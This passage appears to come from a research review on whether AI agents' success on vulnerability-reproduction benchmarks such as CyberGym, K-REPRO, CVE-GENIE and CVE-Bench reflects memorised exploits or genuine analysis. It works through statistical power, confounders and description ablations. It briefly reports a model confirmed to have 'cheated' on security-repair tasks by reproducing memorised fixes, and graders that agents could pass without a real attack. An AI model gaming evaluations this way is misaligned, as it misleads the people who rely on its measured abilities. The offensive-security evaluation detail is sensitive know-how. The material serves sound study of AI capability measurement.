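The 7.85 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. To detect a fall from 55% to 45%, a study needs 7.85 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 vulnerabilities per group. K-REPRO had groups of 58 and 42, which gave it 80% power only for gaps of about 28 points or more, such as a fall from 59% to 31%. If recall had added ten points, the study would have found a significant difference at most about one time in six.

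KernelCTF yields about three usable flaws a month, so collecting a later group of 390 would take more than ten years, and by then nobody would be using the models.

When success rates are low, an important effect may be only a few percentage points, so a study needs even more flaws to detect it. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, which would mean that recall accounted for half of the earlier successes, takes about 430 flaws per group. For GPT-4.1, CyberGym has 1,365 earlier flaws, which is more than enough, but only 142 later ones, which contribute about 85% of the statistical uncertainty in the gap. With those numbers, Wang and colleagues would have detected a halving of GPT-4.1's success rate less than half the time.

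Running the agents more often only partly substitutes for testing more flaws. When Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max twice, 45 flaws succeeded both times and 37 failed both times. They then kept rerunning the 37 failures and got only one more success. Most of the variation was therefore between flaws, and repeating the test would not show whether the 42 later flaws were unusually easy or hard.

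### Confounders that make recall look larger

A bigger sample would narrow the interval but would not remove confounders.

Flaws found in later years may be harder to trigger, because reviewers and automated testing tools tend to find a program's easy flaws first. An agent with no memory of any exploit would then do worse after the cutoff, and the drop would look like recall. Newer flaws aren't always harder, because developers also write new code with easy flaws, and the JavaVulBench results suggested that the earlier items were harder.

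K-REPRO shows how much the choice of flaws can matter. Pu and colleagues also ran their agent on 85 older kernel flaws found by Syzbot, Google's automated kernel-testing service, to compare it with SyzDirect, a conventional testing tool. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 57 of them, or 67%, compared with 56% of the KernelCTF flaws. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap across the training cutoff. The researchers attribute it to difficulty, since Syzbot's collection leaves out flaws too complex for automated tools to trigger reliably, while KernelCTF includes many hard race conditions. But Syzbot also publishes programs that trigger its flaws, so recall may have contributed too, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

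Older code also appears more often in training data. A model may have read a 2019 version of a library many times, along with tutorials and discussions about it, but little or none of the code written after the model's training cutoff. It would then understand the older targets better and succeed on them more often, even without remembering an exploit. This confounder is probably weak in K-REPRO, where every flaw is in the same long-lived kernel. Success rates were also similar across the main parts of the kernel, although Pu and colleagues suggest that all of those parts are well documented publicly.

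### Confounders that hide recall

Stated training cutoffs are often imprecise. A developer may give a date for the main body of training data and then train the model further on newer material. Some flaws in the later group would then have been available to the model. If a quarter of the later group had the same exposure as the earlier group, a true gap of eight points would appear as six. Training data also contains less about flaws disclosed shortly before the cutoff, because people go on writing about a flaw for months after its disclosure.

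Sorting by CVE entry date also narrows the gap when a bug report or patch came out before the cutoff but the CVE entry came out after it.

The largest of these problems may be that most old flaws never had a public exploit. SEC-bench cites a finding that only 4.2% of 75,807 CVEs had public exploit code within a year. A model can't recall an exploit that nobody published, so exploit recall may have been impossible for most flaws in the earlier group.

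The size of this dilution is easy to calculate. Suppose that an agent can trigger a share s of all flaws by analysis, that a share e of the earlier flaws had an exploit in the training data, and that memory rescues a share m of the exposed flaws that analysis would have failed on. If exposed flaws are otherwise typical, the expected gap is:

e × m × (1 − s)

With e at 4.2% and s at 10%, the gap would be only 3.8 points even if the model had memorised every public exploit perfectly. A gap of that size fits within the intervals for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Under the formula, the gap also shrinks as agents get better at analysis, because they fail on fewer tasks that recall could have solved.

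Exposure in K-REPRO was probably higher than 4.2%, because KernelCTF publishes exploit code for many of its flaws. Exposure in CyberGym is hard to estimate. OSS-Fuzz generates a PoC for every flaw, and the ARVO collection packages these PoCs in public software images. But they are often binary files with no explanation, and are less likely to end up in a model's training text than an exploit on a web page.

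K-REPRO's small gap may therefore overstate recall, because harder new flaws or familiar old code could explain the whole gap. For the three CyberGym models with no drop after the cutoff, the bigger concern is understating recall, because blurred dates and unexposed flaws could have hidden some of it.

### Adjusting for a known confounder

Researchers can control for a confounder they have recorded by comparing cases that match on it. Pu and colleagues did this to check that out-of-bounds errors really were easier to trigger than use-after-free and double-free errors, the two types that involve released memory. Race conditions were a confounder because they were harder to trigger and made up 27% of the errors involving released memory but only 6% of the out-of-bounds errors.

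They therefore divided the flaws into race conditions and others, and compared the two types of error within each group. These are the results for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, leaving out two flaws of rare types:

| | Out-of-bounds errors triggered | Use-after-free and double-free errors triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Race conditions | 1 of 1 | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Other flaws | 13 of 15 (87%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
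| All | 14 of 16 (88%) | 42 of 82 (51%) |

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test combines the comparisons from the groups. Among the flaws that were not race conditions, the agent triggered 49 of 75. If the type of error made no difference, it would have triggered 9.8 of the 15 out-of-bounds errors in that group on average, but it triggered 13. Among the race conditions, it triggered 1 out-of-bounds error, compared with an expected 0.3. The total was therefore 14, compared with an expected 10.1. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 1.7 in either direction, so an excess of 3.9 is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.023).

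A companion calculation estimates the size of the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 14 to 2 for out-of-bounds errors and 42 to 40 for use-after-free and double-free errors. The ratio of the second odds to the first is 0.15 without any adjustment and 0.20 after adjusting for race conditions. Race conditions therefore explained only a little of the difference. The evidence is thin, because the agent failed on only two out-of-bounds errors and only one of those errors was a race condition.

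The same method works for the training cutoff. A researcher would compare earlier with later flaws among the race conditions, do the same among the other flaws, and combine the two results. In K-REPRO this would have changed little, since race conditions were about equally common among earlier and later flaws. But if half of the later flaws had been race conditions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's success rate would have dropped from about 56% to 47% even if recall had no effect. Making the comparison separately for race conditions and other flaws would have removed that false gap.

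CyberGym's crash types would be natural groups for such an analysis. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate ranged from 11% to 25% across the ten most common types, so a change in the mix of types after the cutoff could affect the result. Wang and colleagues recalculated their overall scores with equal weight for every crash type and every project, and their conclusions about models and agents held.

Stratification can't adjust for a property that nobody has recorded, such as how much people wrote about each flaw before the cutoff. It also divides small samples into smaller ones. K-REPRO's later group has only ten race conditions, so a comparison within that group would show very little by itself.

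### What low success rates rule out

Wang and colleagues make an argument from low success rates that does not depend on comparing dates. If models were copying published solutions wholesale, they should have succeeded far more often and with far less work. The researchers add that triggering a flaw takes a complex reasoning process that is not publicly available for training.

How the agents worked supports this. Most of Claude Sonnet 4's successes came after 20 to 80 steps. In one transcript, GPT-4.1 searched an image-processing program for the function named in the description, found a sample image among the project's test files and altered it. The program did not crash, so the agent altered the file again, and the second version triggered the flaw. A model reciting a stored PoC would not need the sample file.

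Success also depended on factors that don't change what a model has memorized. GPT-5 triggered 7.7% of flaws with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs, the scores were similar, but the agents succeeded on different flaws. Together they triggered 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. If the agents had succeeded mainly by recalling PoCs, the flaws they triggered should have overlapped much more, although chance would explain some of the variation.

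Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, give further evidence of this kind. They selected 203 of CyberGym's flaws and gave an agent the location of each flaw, a map of the code paths leading to it, and feedback on which code each failed attempt had reached. They withheld the description. This help more than doubled the success rate of DeepSeek 3.1, a weak model on this task, to 42%. With DeepSeek 3.2, the agent triggered 130 of the 203 flaws, compared with 56 for a GPT-5 agent that had the description and a crash report. In one case, feedback showed that the agent's input had run only 10% of a function, and the agent worked out which part of the file was making the program stop early.

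In K-REPRO, Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that their agents never triggered in any version of the experiment, even though KernelCTF had published write-ups of them. The agents had misunderstood the cause of eight of these flaws. In one case, the agents inferred from the patch that the flaw corrupted a particular kind of kernel object, while the published exploit shows that it corrupts a related one. A model that remembered the exploit would probably not have made that mistake, provided the exploit came out before the cutoff.

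This evidence makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for most of the successes in these studies, but it does not rule out partial memory. A model that has only a vague memory of which file format or setting matters would still need many steps and benefit from more reasoning and better feedback.

### Whether the argument survives higher scores

CyberGym scores are now too high to support an argument from low success rates. On this benchmark, created by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 67% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%, with one attempt at each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security researchers, reached 85.6% in June 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026). The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim more than 90%.

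Some of the rise since 2025 comes from different test conditions. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with its own testing software. Wang and colleagues had also turned off extended reasoning for most of their models to save money. But the old argument still fails despite these differences, because a success rate of 83% barely limits how many PoCs a model could have recalled.

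The amount of work involved is still some evidence against recall. In CyberGym, 65.7% of the flaws have a known PoC longer than 100 bytes. Even if Mythos Preview triggered every flaw with a shorter PoC, it must have triggered about 74% of the rest to score 83%. Reproducing that many long inputs byte for byte from memory would be remarkable, especially since the median PoC is 259 bytes long and the longest is about a megabyte. But an agent does not have to match the known PoC, and a model could remember how to build a suitable file without remembering the file itself.

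Newer models have also had more chance to learn the answers. CyberGym has been public since June 2025, so models trained after that could have seen the benchmark and discussions of how to solve it, as well as the original flaws. depthfirst argues that developers optimise their systems for any fixed, open set of tasks until the scores lose their meaning. It also found that some apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark, such as descriptions that did not match the patch, and concluded that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect optimisation for this one test.

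The security company Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved repairing vulnerable code. According to Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work*, the company confirmed cheating on 38 of them, almost always because the model had reproduced the developers' own fix from its training data. Endor Labs stresses that repairing code is a different skill from reproducing vulnerabilities, which is what CyberGym tests. Fixes are also easier to memorise than most of CyberGym's PoCs, because they are source code in public repositories. But KernelCTF's exploits are public source code too, so a current model could plausibly have memorised some of them.

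## Do agents do better when an exploit has been published?

Most old flaws never had a public exploit, so a comparison by date mixes the few flaws whose exploits a model could have learned with the many that had none. Sorting flaws by whether an exploit was public before the training cutoff separates these two groups.

No study appears to have compared agents' success rates on flaws with and without a public exploit while withholding the exploit from the agents, so we still don't know whether publishing an exploit helps them. The closest published result is a breakdown for the CVE-GENIE system, whose agents were given the proof-of-concept exploits.

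Comparing flaws with and without a public exploit would be much more sensitive than comparing flaws by date. Suppose that an agent can trigger 10% of flaws by analysis, and that recall lets it trigger half of the others if their exploits were in its training data. If only 4.2% of the flaws from before the cutoff had a public exploit, as in the finding that SEC-bench cites, recall would create a gap of 1.9 percentage points between flaws from before and after the cutoff. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 4,300 flaws per group. The gap between flaws with and without a public exploit would be 45 points, which would take only about 13 flaws per group to detect. The 45-point gap is an ideal case, because not every public exploit ends up in a model's training data.

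### Recording whether an exploit was public

A search for public exploits should cover the links in the NVD entry, the vendor's advisory, the project's bug tracker, Metasploit, code-hosting sites such as GitHub, and Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The researcher should record PoCs and working exploits separately, because many flaws have only a PoC.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview worked from security patches. It produced PoCs for 14 of 18 Firefox flaws but working exploits for only 8. On 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, it produced 18 PoCs and 8 working exploits. If the public record had the same proportions, counting PoCs as exploits would move a third of the Firefox flaws and nearly half of the Windows flaws from one group to the other.

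The right definition of a published exploit depends on the test. In CyberGym, the agent only has to cause a crash, so a remembered proof of concept (PoC) is a complete answer. In ExploitGym, the agent is given an input that triggers the flaw, so remembering a working exploit would help it much more than remembering a PoC.

The date of the exploit also matters, since a model can't have learned one published after its training cutoff. Showing that a flaw had no public exploit is easier. If a thorough search today finds none, there was probably none before the cutoff either, unless someone posted one and later deleted it.

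Existing scores and catalogues are poor substitutes for searching for a published exploit. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have used against real systems. Attackers may have used a private exploit, so a listed flaw need not have a public one. The catalogue may also omit a flaw that has a public exploit, for example because it is in an obscure program that nobody has attacked.

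*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes the limits of two other sources. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. Its inputs include whether exploit code exists, but the scoring doesn't include a check that the code works. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization distinguishes between no exploitation, a PoC and active exploitation, but someone has to assess each flaw by hand. It also has no separate category for a working exploit that is public but unused.

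Some public material is hard to classify:

| Material | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code in an exploit archive or on GitHub | As a PoC or working exploit, after checking that it works | Much of the early React2Shell code did not exploit the real flaw |
| A CVE description that includes the attack input | As a PoC | The entry for a flaw in the web application Demokratian |
| A test that developers add with the patch | As a PoC, if it triggers the flaw | The patch for CVE-2024-4340 in sqlparse, a Python library |
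| An image or video of the attack | Separately, because a language model is less likely to have learned from it | Some of the PoCs for 100 web flaws in a 2025 study |
| A listing in CISA's catalogue | As evidence of attacks, not as a public exploit | CISA's listing of React2Shell |

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), who assembled the set of 100 web flaws, give the Demokratian example in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*. An agent given only the Demokratian description would already have most of a PoC. Tests added with a patch cause a similar problem, and Xiao and colleagues removed them from the Firefox patches before giving the patches to the models.

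Zhao and colleagues cite research finding that nearly half of disclosed CVEs have either no working PoC or one that others cannot reproduce. Their own study also changed the public record, because NVD accepted 14 PoCs that their models had written and Exploit-DB accepted nine. A researcher who later checked those flaws for public exploits, without looking at dates, might wrongly conclude that the models had copied them.

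### Which flaws attract public exploits

People are more likely to write exploits for flaws that are easy to exploit, severe, or in popular software. An agent may therefore do better on flaws with public exploits without recalling the exploits themselves. The model has probably also read more about how popular software works, which gives it a further advantage.

Differences in difficulty alone can create a large gap in success rates. Suppose an agent remembers no exploits and can exploit 60% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones. If three-quarters of the flaws with public exploits are easy, and only one-quarter of the others are, the agent will exploit 50% of the first group and 30% of the second.

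Selection can also make the flaws with public exploits harder than the rest. KernelCTF's public exploits, for example, include many for difficult flaws. If a test set combined KernelCTF cases with easier kernel bugs that nobody had exploited, an agent might do worse on the flaws with public exploits even if it remembered some of those exploits.

Little evidence shows how strong the confounder is for AI agents. Shaikh's system, FORGE, builds a small application around the vulnerable version of a software package, and an agent then attacks it. Across 603 CVEs, the success rate was between 67.7% and 68.6% in the three lower EPSS bands, and 62.5% for CVEs with a score of at least 0.1. The success rate was also about the same at every severity level. These results might suggest that flaws likely to attract attackers are no easier for an agent.

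However, 179 of the 194 failures happened because FORGE could not build or run the application, not because the exploit failed. When the application ran, the agent triggered the flaw 409 times out of 424, so success rates could hardly differ between easy and hard flaws. The top EPSS band also contained only about 32 CVEs. Shaikh adds that the CVEs all came from one dataset and may have been unusually similar in difficulty.

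The Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues are more informative. Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and for five of the other seven. All 21 flaws came after the model's training cutoff, so exploit recall is an unlikely explanation. Microsoft's ratings did not identify the flaws that were hard for the agent to trigger, but the ratings concern exploitation in real attacks, which takes much more than causing a crash.

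Many existing benchmarks offer no comparison because either nearly all their flaws have published exploits or nearly all lack them. ExploitGym's developers say that complete solutions to most of its tasks are not widely available. The flaws in *ExploitBench* (2026), which come from Chrome's JavaScript engine, are public and have write-ups. Its researchers saw agents recalling general techniques for building attacks, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation of specific exploits. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an attack by a route that the benchmark's first author and the original exploit's author had privately rejected as too complex, so the model is unlikely to have copied it from the published exploit.

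### Rohlf's critique of the GPT-4 study

The idea that public exploits might explain an agent's success arose soon after Fang and colleagues published their test of GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities. On 21 April 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf responded with *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). The next day, Koshy (2024) recommended it to the security mailing list Dailydave in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*.

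Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. The NVD entries linked to all of these exploits, and most were a few lines long. He argued that the agent had probably found and adapted them, since it could search the web. He described it as an intelligent scanner and crawler, and saw no evidence that it could devise exploits by itself.

This argument is mainly about search, not memory. Only four of the 15 vulnerabilities predate GPT-4's training cutoff, and one of those, the database attack ACIDRain, has no CVE number and so no NVD entry. At most three of Rohlf's 11 exploits can therefore be for flaws published before the cutoff, and at least eight must be for later ones. GPT-4 could have looked up those eight exploits, but it could have memorised them only if they had circulated before the CVE entries appeared.

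It is possible to work out roughly how the agent did with and without a public exploit. The agent failed on two flaws, one in Iris and one in Hertzbeat, and Rohlf says that the Hertzbeat advisory contains a PoC. If he counted Hertzbeat among his 11, there are only two possibilities:

| Iris flaw | Success with a public exploit | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Had no public exploit | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
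| Had a public exploit | 9 of 11 | 4 of 4 |

In both cases, the agent succeeded on at least three vulnerabilities for which Rohlf reported no public exploit. This weakens the claim that the agent depended on existing exploits. But one of the three was ACIDRain, which an academic paper had described in 2017. Four vulnerabilities are also too few to estimate a success rate.

Rohlf also gave GPT-4 a CVE description without any search results. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits provide. He reports only one attempt, while Fang and colleagues allowed five per vulnerability, and only 40% of all their attempts succeeded. Rohlf's single failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent needed a public exploit.

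The agent's transcripts could have settled much of the dispute by showing whether it opened an exploit before attacking. Fang and colleagues did not publish them, and Rohlf criticised the study for this. Because the agent had web access, even a large gap in success rate between flaws with and without public exploits would not have shown whether it remembered the exploits or looked them up.

### Anyday's 80% figure

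In November 2026, the security company Anyday Security reported in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* that it had given GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), hundreds of patched flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browser engines and the Windows and Linux kernels. The model received only the advisory and the patch for each flaw, and it produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them. Anyday says that 80% of the working exploits were for flaws with no public exploit.

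The figure describes the mix of successes, but a test for recall needs the success rate in each group. Anyday does not report how many of the flaws it tested had public exploits, or how many working exploits the model built. As an illustration, suppose that it tested 400 flaws and the model built 100 working exploits, 80 of them for flaws with no public exploit. The two success rates would then depend entirely on the mix of flaws tested:

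| Flaws tested, with and without a public exploit | Success with a public exploit | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 380 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 of 380 (21%) |
| 80 and 320 | 20 of 80 (25%) | 80 of 320 (25%) |
| 160 and 240 | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 80 of 240 (33%) |

The same 80% could therefore come from an agent that did far better on flaws with public exploits, equally well on both kinds, or worse on those with public exploits. If 4.2% of Anyday's flaws had public exploits, the model would have succeeded almost six times as often on those as on the rest. The true share could be quite different, because browser engines and kernels attract a lot of research.

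The 80% does support the narrower conclusion that, if Anyday searched thoroughly, the model cannot have copied those exploits from public code, either from memory or from the web. The company describes one example in detail, CVE-2026-52924, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that developers fixed in June 2026. Anyday found no public exploit for it, but its system built one that lets an ordinary user take control of the machine. This cost $48.65, compared with a median of $25.42 per working exploit.

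Anyday Security checked NVD, CISA's catalogue and public exploit repositories. If it counted a listing in CISA's catalogue as a public exploit, it would have misclassified some flaws. Anyday also has a commercial interest in the result, because it supplies the exploits to security teams and argues that they can no longer rely on there being no public exploit.

### CVE-GENIE's results with and without a PoC

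*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest relevant breakdown. Its system, CVE-GENIE, starts with a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, produces a proof of concept or exploit, and writes a program to check it. With up to three runs per CVE, it reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025.

For the 25 most common types of flaw, the researchers report success separately for CVEs with and without a PoC in the advisory. The table shows five of these types and a total calculated by adding up all 25 rows.

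| Type of flaw | PoC in the advisory | No PoC in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 43 of 94 (46%) | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Path traversal | 11 of 22 (50%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Improper access control | 16 of 26 (62%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Code injection | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| All 25 types | 178 of 319 (56%) | 117 of 271 (43%) |

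The overall gap is about 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 21. Differences in the mix of flaw types do not explain it. If a PoC made no difference within any type, the system would have reproduced about 159 of the 319 CVEs with a PoC, but it reproduced 178. A Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test stratified by flaw type gives a p-value of about 0.001. These calculations are approximate because a CVE with more than one type may appear in several rows.

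Another figure in the paper points in the opposite direction. The paper reports that 231 of the 428 reproduced CVEs had no PoC and that about 49% of all 841 lacked one, implying success rates of about 56% without a PoC and 46% with one. To match the breakdown, CVE-GENIE would have had to reproduce about 114 of 141 CVEs without a PoC outside the 25 common types, but only 19 of 110 with one, which is hard to believe. If 231 is instead the number that had a PoC, the rates become 54% with a PoC and 48% without, which fits the breakdown much better.

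Even if the gap is real, recall is an unlikely cause. All the CVEs were published after the training cutoffs of the two models that CVE-GENIE used, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The system also extracted any PoC from the advisory and gave it to the agent, which then had to make it work. The result mainly reflects the value of having a PoC, along with any other differences between the groups. For example, an advisory with a PoC may explain more about the flaw, or concern a flaw that was easier to reproduce.

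Ullah and colleagues recorded only whether the advisory contained a PoC, so some CVEs in the other group may have had public exploits elsewhere. Even so, a 13-point gap can arise with little or no recall, so a similar gap in a study of older flaws would not by itself show that a model had memorised their exploits.

### Giving an agent a PoC and taking it away

A controlled test avoids selection bias because the agent attempts the same flaws with and without a PoC. Ullah and colleagues ran such a test on 15 CVEs that their system had reproduced consistently. When they removed the advisories and PoCs, it reproduced 11. The system mostly had trouble setting up the software and verifying the result, not creating the exploit, because it had also lost information in the advisories such as the required software versions. The test therefore measured the value of the whole advisory, not just the PoC.

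Ullah and colleagues' separate case study of the sqlparse flaw shows how hard it is to remove every copy of a PoC. Without the advisory, the agent found the test the developers had added with their patch and worked out a very similar PoC from it.

The kernel tests by Jang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the PoC. Agents given a PoC succeeded in only 113 of 495 attempts (about 23%). Having a PoC in the instructions is much like remembering it perfectly, so an agent that had memorised every PoC could expect a similar success rate on these tasks. Remembering complete working exploits could raise the rate further.

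*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined stored proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) in penetration testing, where testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers ran 13 open-source AI systems and two simpler baselines twice on each of 22 web challenges, all with the model DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. Six of the AI systems had a store of security knowledge, and the researchers repeated the tests without it.

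One challenge used CVE-2021-42013, a flaw in the Apache web server that lets an attacker read files and run commands. The system CTFSOLVER had a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) for this flaw in its store and automatically ran stored PoCs against the pages it found. It succeeded in both runs with the store. Without the store it failed, sometimes because it did not identify the CVE and sometimes because it identified the CVE but could not exploit it.

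The logs show that CTFSOLVER took its attack from the stored PoC. Its success shows that a system can run an exploit it has been given, but we learn little from it about the model's ability to reason. Without the logs, two runs of one challenge would normally be weak evidence, and another system, CyberStrike, solved the same challenge only after losing its store.

Removing a store removes its PoCs along with everything else in it. Four of the six systems scored higher overall without their stores. Cruiser improved the most, from 42 points to 57, because its store contained example passwords that had diverted it from finding the right ones. Comparing overall scores with and without a store therefore cannot measure the value of PoCs alone.

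The other systems' attempts at the Apache challenge are more relevant to recall. The flaw dates from 2021, so accounts of it have had years to enter training data. The agents identified the correct CVE in 25 of the 30 total runs, usually in the model's first response after receiving the server's version number. Only eight of those 25 runs succeeded, including the two in which CTFSOLVER used its stored PoC. In the other 17, the agents worked out how to read files but never tried to extend the attack to run commands.

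The model evidently knew about the flaw but could not reliably produce a working exploit. A public exploit is therefore only a sign that recall was possible, even when the model can name the flaw. Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the challenge more reliably in one of the systems. Those models may have remembered more of the exploit or been better at working out the missing step, but their success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

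## What does removing the vulnerability description show?

An ablation avoids the differences in difficulty that can distort comparisons by disclosure date or by whether a public exploit exists. Several research groups have removed or weakened the description of the flaw, and agents' success rates have usually fallen, in one study by 80 percentage points.

The fall in performance without the description shows how much an agent depends on it, but not whether the agent used it to work out an attack or to remember one. A more selective change, such as deleting the CVE number but keeping the technical details, would better separate the two.

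### GPT-4's fall from 87% to 7%

Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 vulnerabilities (87%) when given the CVE description and five attempts at each. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). Chance can't plausibly explain a drop this large, even in such a small study.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of these five. The researchers concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

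Failure to find the flaw accounts for most of the fall. If GPT-4 had exploited the five flaws it identified as reliably as it exploited flaws with a description, it would have succeeded on about four. It succeeded on one, possibly because it had fewer tries. With the description, 40% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, if GPT-4 identified each of the five flaws in only one attempt, it would have exploited two of them on average, and one or none about a third of the time.

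Some of the fall in the success rate may also reflect how poorly the agent, a program of only 91 lines, organised its search. Without a description, it listed several kinds of attack but typically chose one and kept trying variations of it. It took 21.3 actions on average, compared with 24.3 with the description, although it had much more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text the model could process at once partly explains this, and they expect better planning to raise the success rate.

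Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws disclosed after its training cutoff, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine does, and GPT-4 exploited nine of these later flaws when given the description, so the researchers may have divided by nine. If so, all five flaws that GPT-4 identified were disclosed after the cutoff, and it identified none of the four disclosed earlier. Recall would tend to favor the earlier flaws, although a split this uneven would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

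### Why the fall does not isolate recall

Two agents could both exploit 87% of flaws with descriptions and 7% without them, but for different reasons. One remembers exploits but needs a description to retrieve them. The other remembers none but can turn a precise description into an attack, and without one it has to search a whole application.

A description does several jobs at once, and only one of them involves exploit recall:

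| What the description supplies | What the agent loses without it | Does the loss affect exploit recall? |
|---|---|---|
| The location and type of the flaw | A starting point, so it must search the whole program | No |
| The conditions that trigger the flaw | Details that it must now work out from the code | No |
| A CVE number or distinctive wording | A prompt for remembering the exploit | Yes |
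| Search terms, if the agent has web access | A way to look up a published exploit | No |

If GPT-4 had been finding exploits online, as Rohlf argued, part of the fall would reflect worse searching.

Success without a description also doesn't prove that an agent reasoned. In tests by Peng and colleagues, agents usually named the right CVE for an old flaw in the Apache web server as soon as they saw the server's version number. A tester who removes the description but leaves the product and version visible still gives the agent a strong memory cue.

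If losing information never helps an agent, recall that depends on the description can't account for more of the agent's success rate than is lost when the description is removed. For GPT-4, this rough upper limit is 80 percentage points, which is too high to be useful.

### What counts as success without a description

The size of the fall also depends on whether an agent gets credit for exploiting a different flaw from the one in the description.

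In CyberGym, an agent that finds a flaw other than the target gets no credit in principle, even at the lowest information level, where it has no description and may look for any flaw. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at that level, compared with 9.4% (141 of 1,507) with a description. Wang and colleagues report that success was much higher still when the agent had a crash report, and when it had the patch as well.

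A typical CyberGym program has more than a thousand files and almost 400,000 lines of code, and may contain several flaws. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that crashed the patched version too, often because the agent had hit a different flaw. An agent working without a description could therefore find a real flaw and still fail. This makes the description look more valuable than it would if any flaw counted.

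*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite rule: any of eight attacks, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table, counts as a success, whichever flaw the agent used. The study tested three agent programs running on GPT-4o against 40 critical flaws in web applications, with five attempts at each. The agent received the list of acceptable attacks in both settings, and in the one-day setting it also received the flaw's description from NVD.

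The published success rates conflict. The results section gives the highest rates as 13% without the description and 25% with it, but the introduction gives 13% as the highest rate with it. The team's slides for the machine-learning conference ICML also give a maximum of 13%, and the summary of Kang's talk *CVE-Bench* gives 10% for the zero-day setting, where agents get no description. If 10% and 13% are right, the best result with a description included only one more flaw than the best result without one.

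One of the three programs, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it could identify and exploit easier flaws than those described. In a payroll application, for example, it attacked the login form, although the CVE concerned a less accessible page. An agent that follows a description may use its attempts on a hard flaw when an easier one would have earned the same credit.

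The descriptions were also vague. The NVD entry for a flaw in Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin, gives the cause as a missing permission check on "multiple functions" without naming them. CyberGym descriptions, by contrast, usually give a flaw's approximate location and cause. One named both the vulnerable function and the length below which a block of the input file would trigger the flaw. An agent loses much more when a description like that is removed.

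The original CVE-Bench grading also had faults, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) later corrected in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Some tasks involved inferring data from how long a database took to respond, but the grader checked only whether a delay command appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass even if the database never executed the command. In other tasks, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting that server directly. Correcting the first fault lowered success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points, and correcting the second lowered them by up to 10 percentage points.

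Those percentages can't be drops in the score for the whole benchmark. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that the corrections affected nine and three of the 40 tasks, or only 22.5% and 7.5%. The drops were probably measured on the affected tasks alone.

The faulty database check may have distorted the comparison between the two settings. For T-Agent, a team of several agents, database access made up 68% of successes without the description (the zero-day setting) and 30% with it. If the published results relied on the faulty check, they probably overstated T-Agent's success more in the zero-day setting.

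The new version also removes a possible source of recall within the benchmark. The old version used the same secret strings every time, so a model trained on the benchmark's files could have learned them. The containers now generate the secrets when a test starts.

### Removing the explanation but keeping the patch

In a narrower ablation, the K-REPRO study by Pu and colleagues removed the commit message, in which the developer explains the patch, but kept the code changes. The agents therefore still knew where the flaw was.

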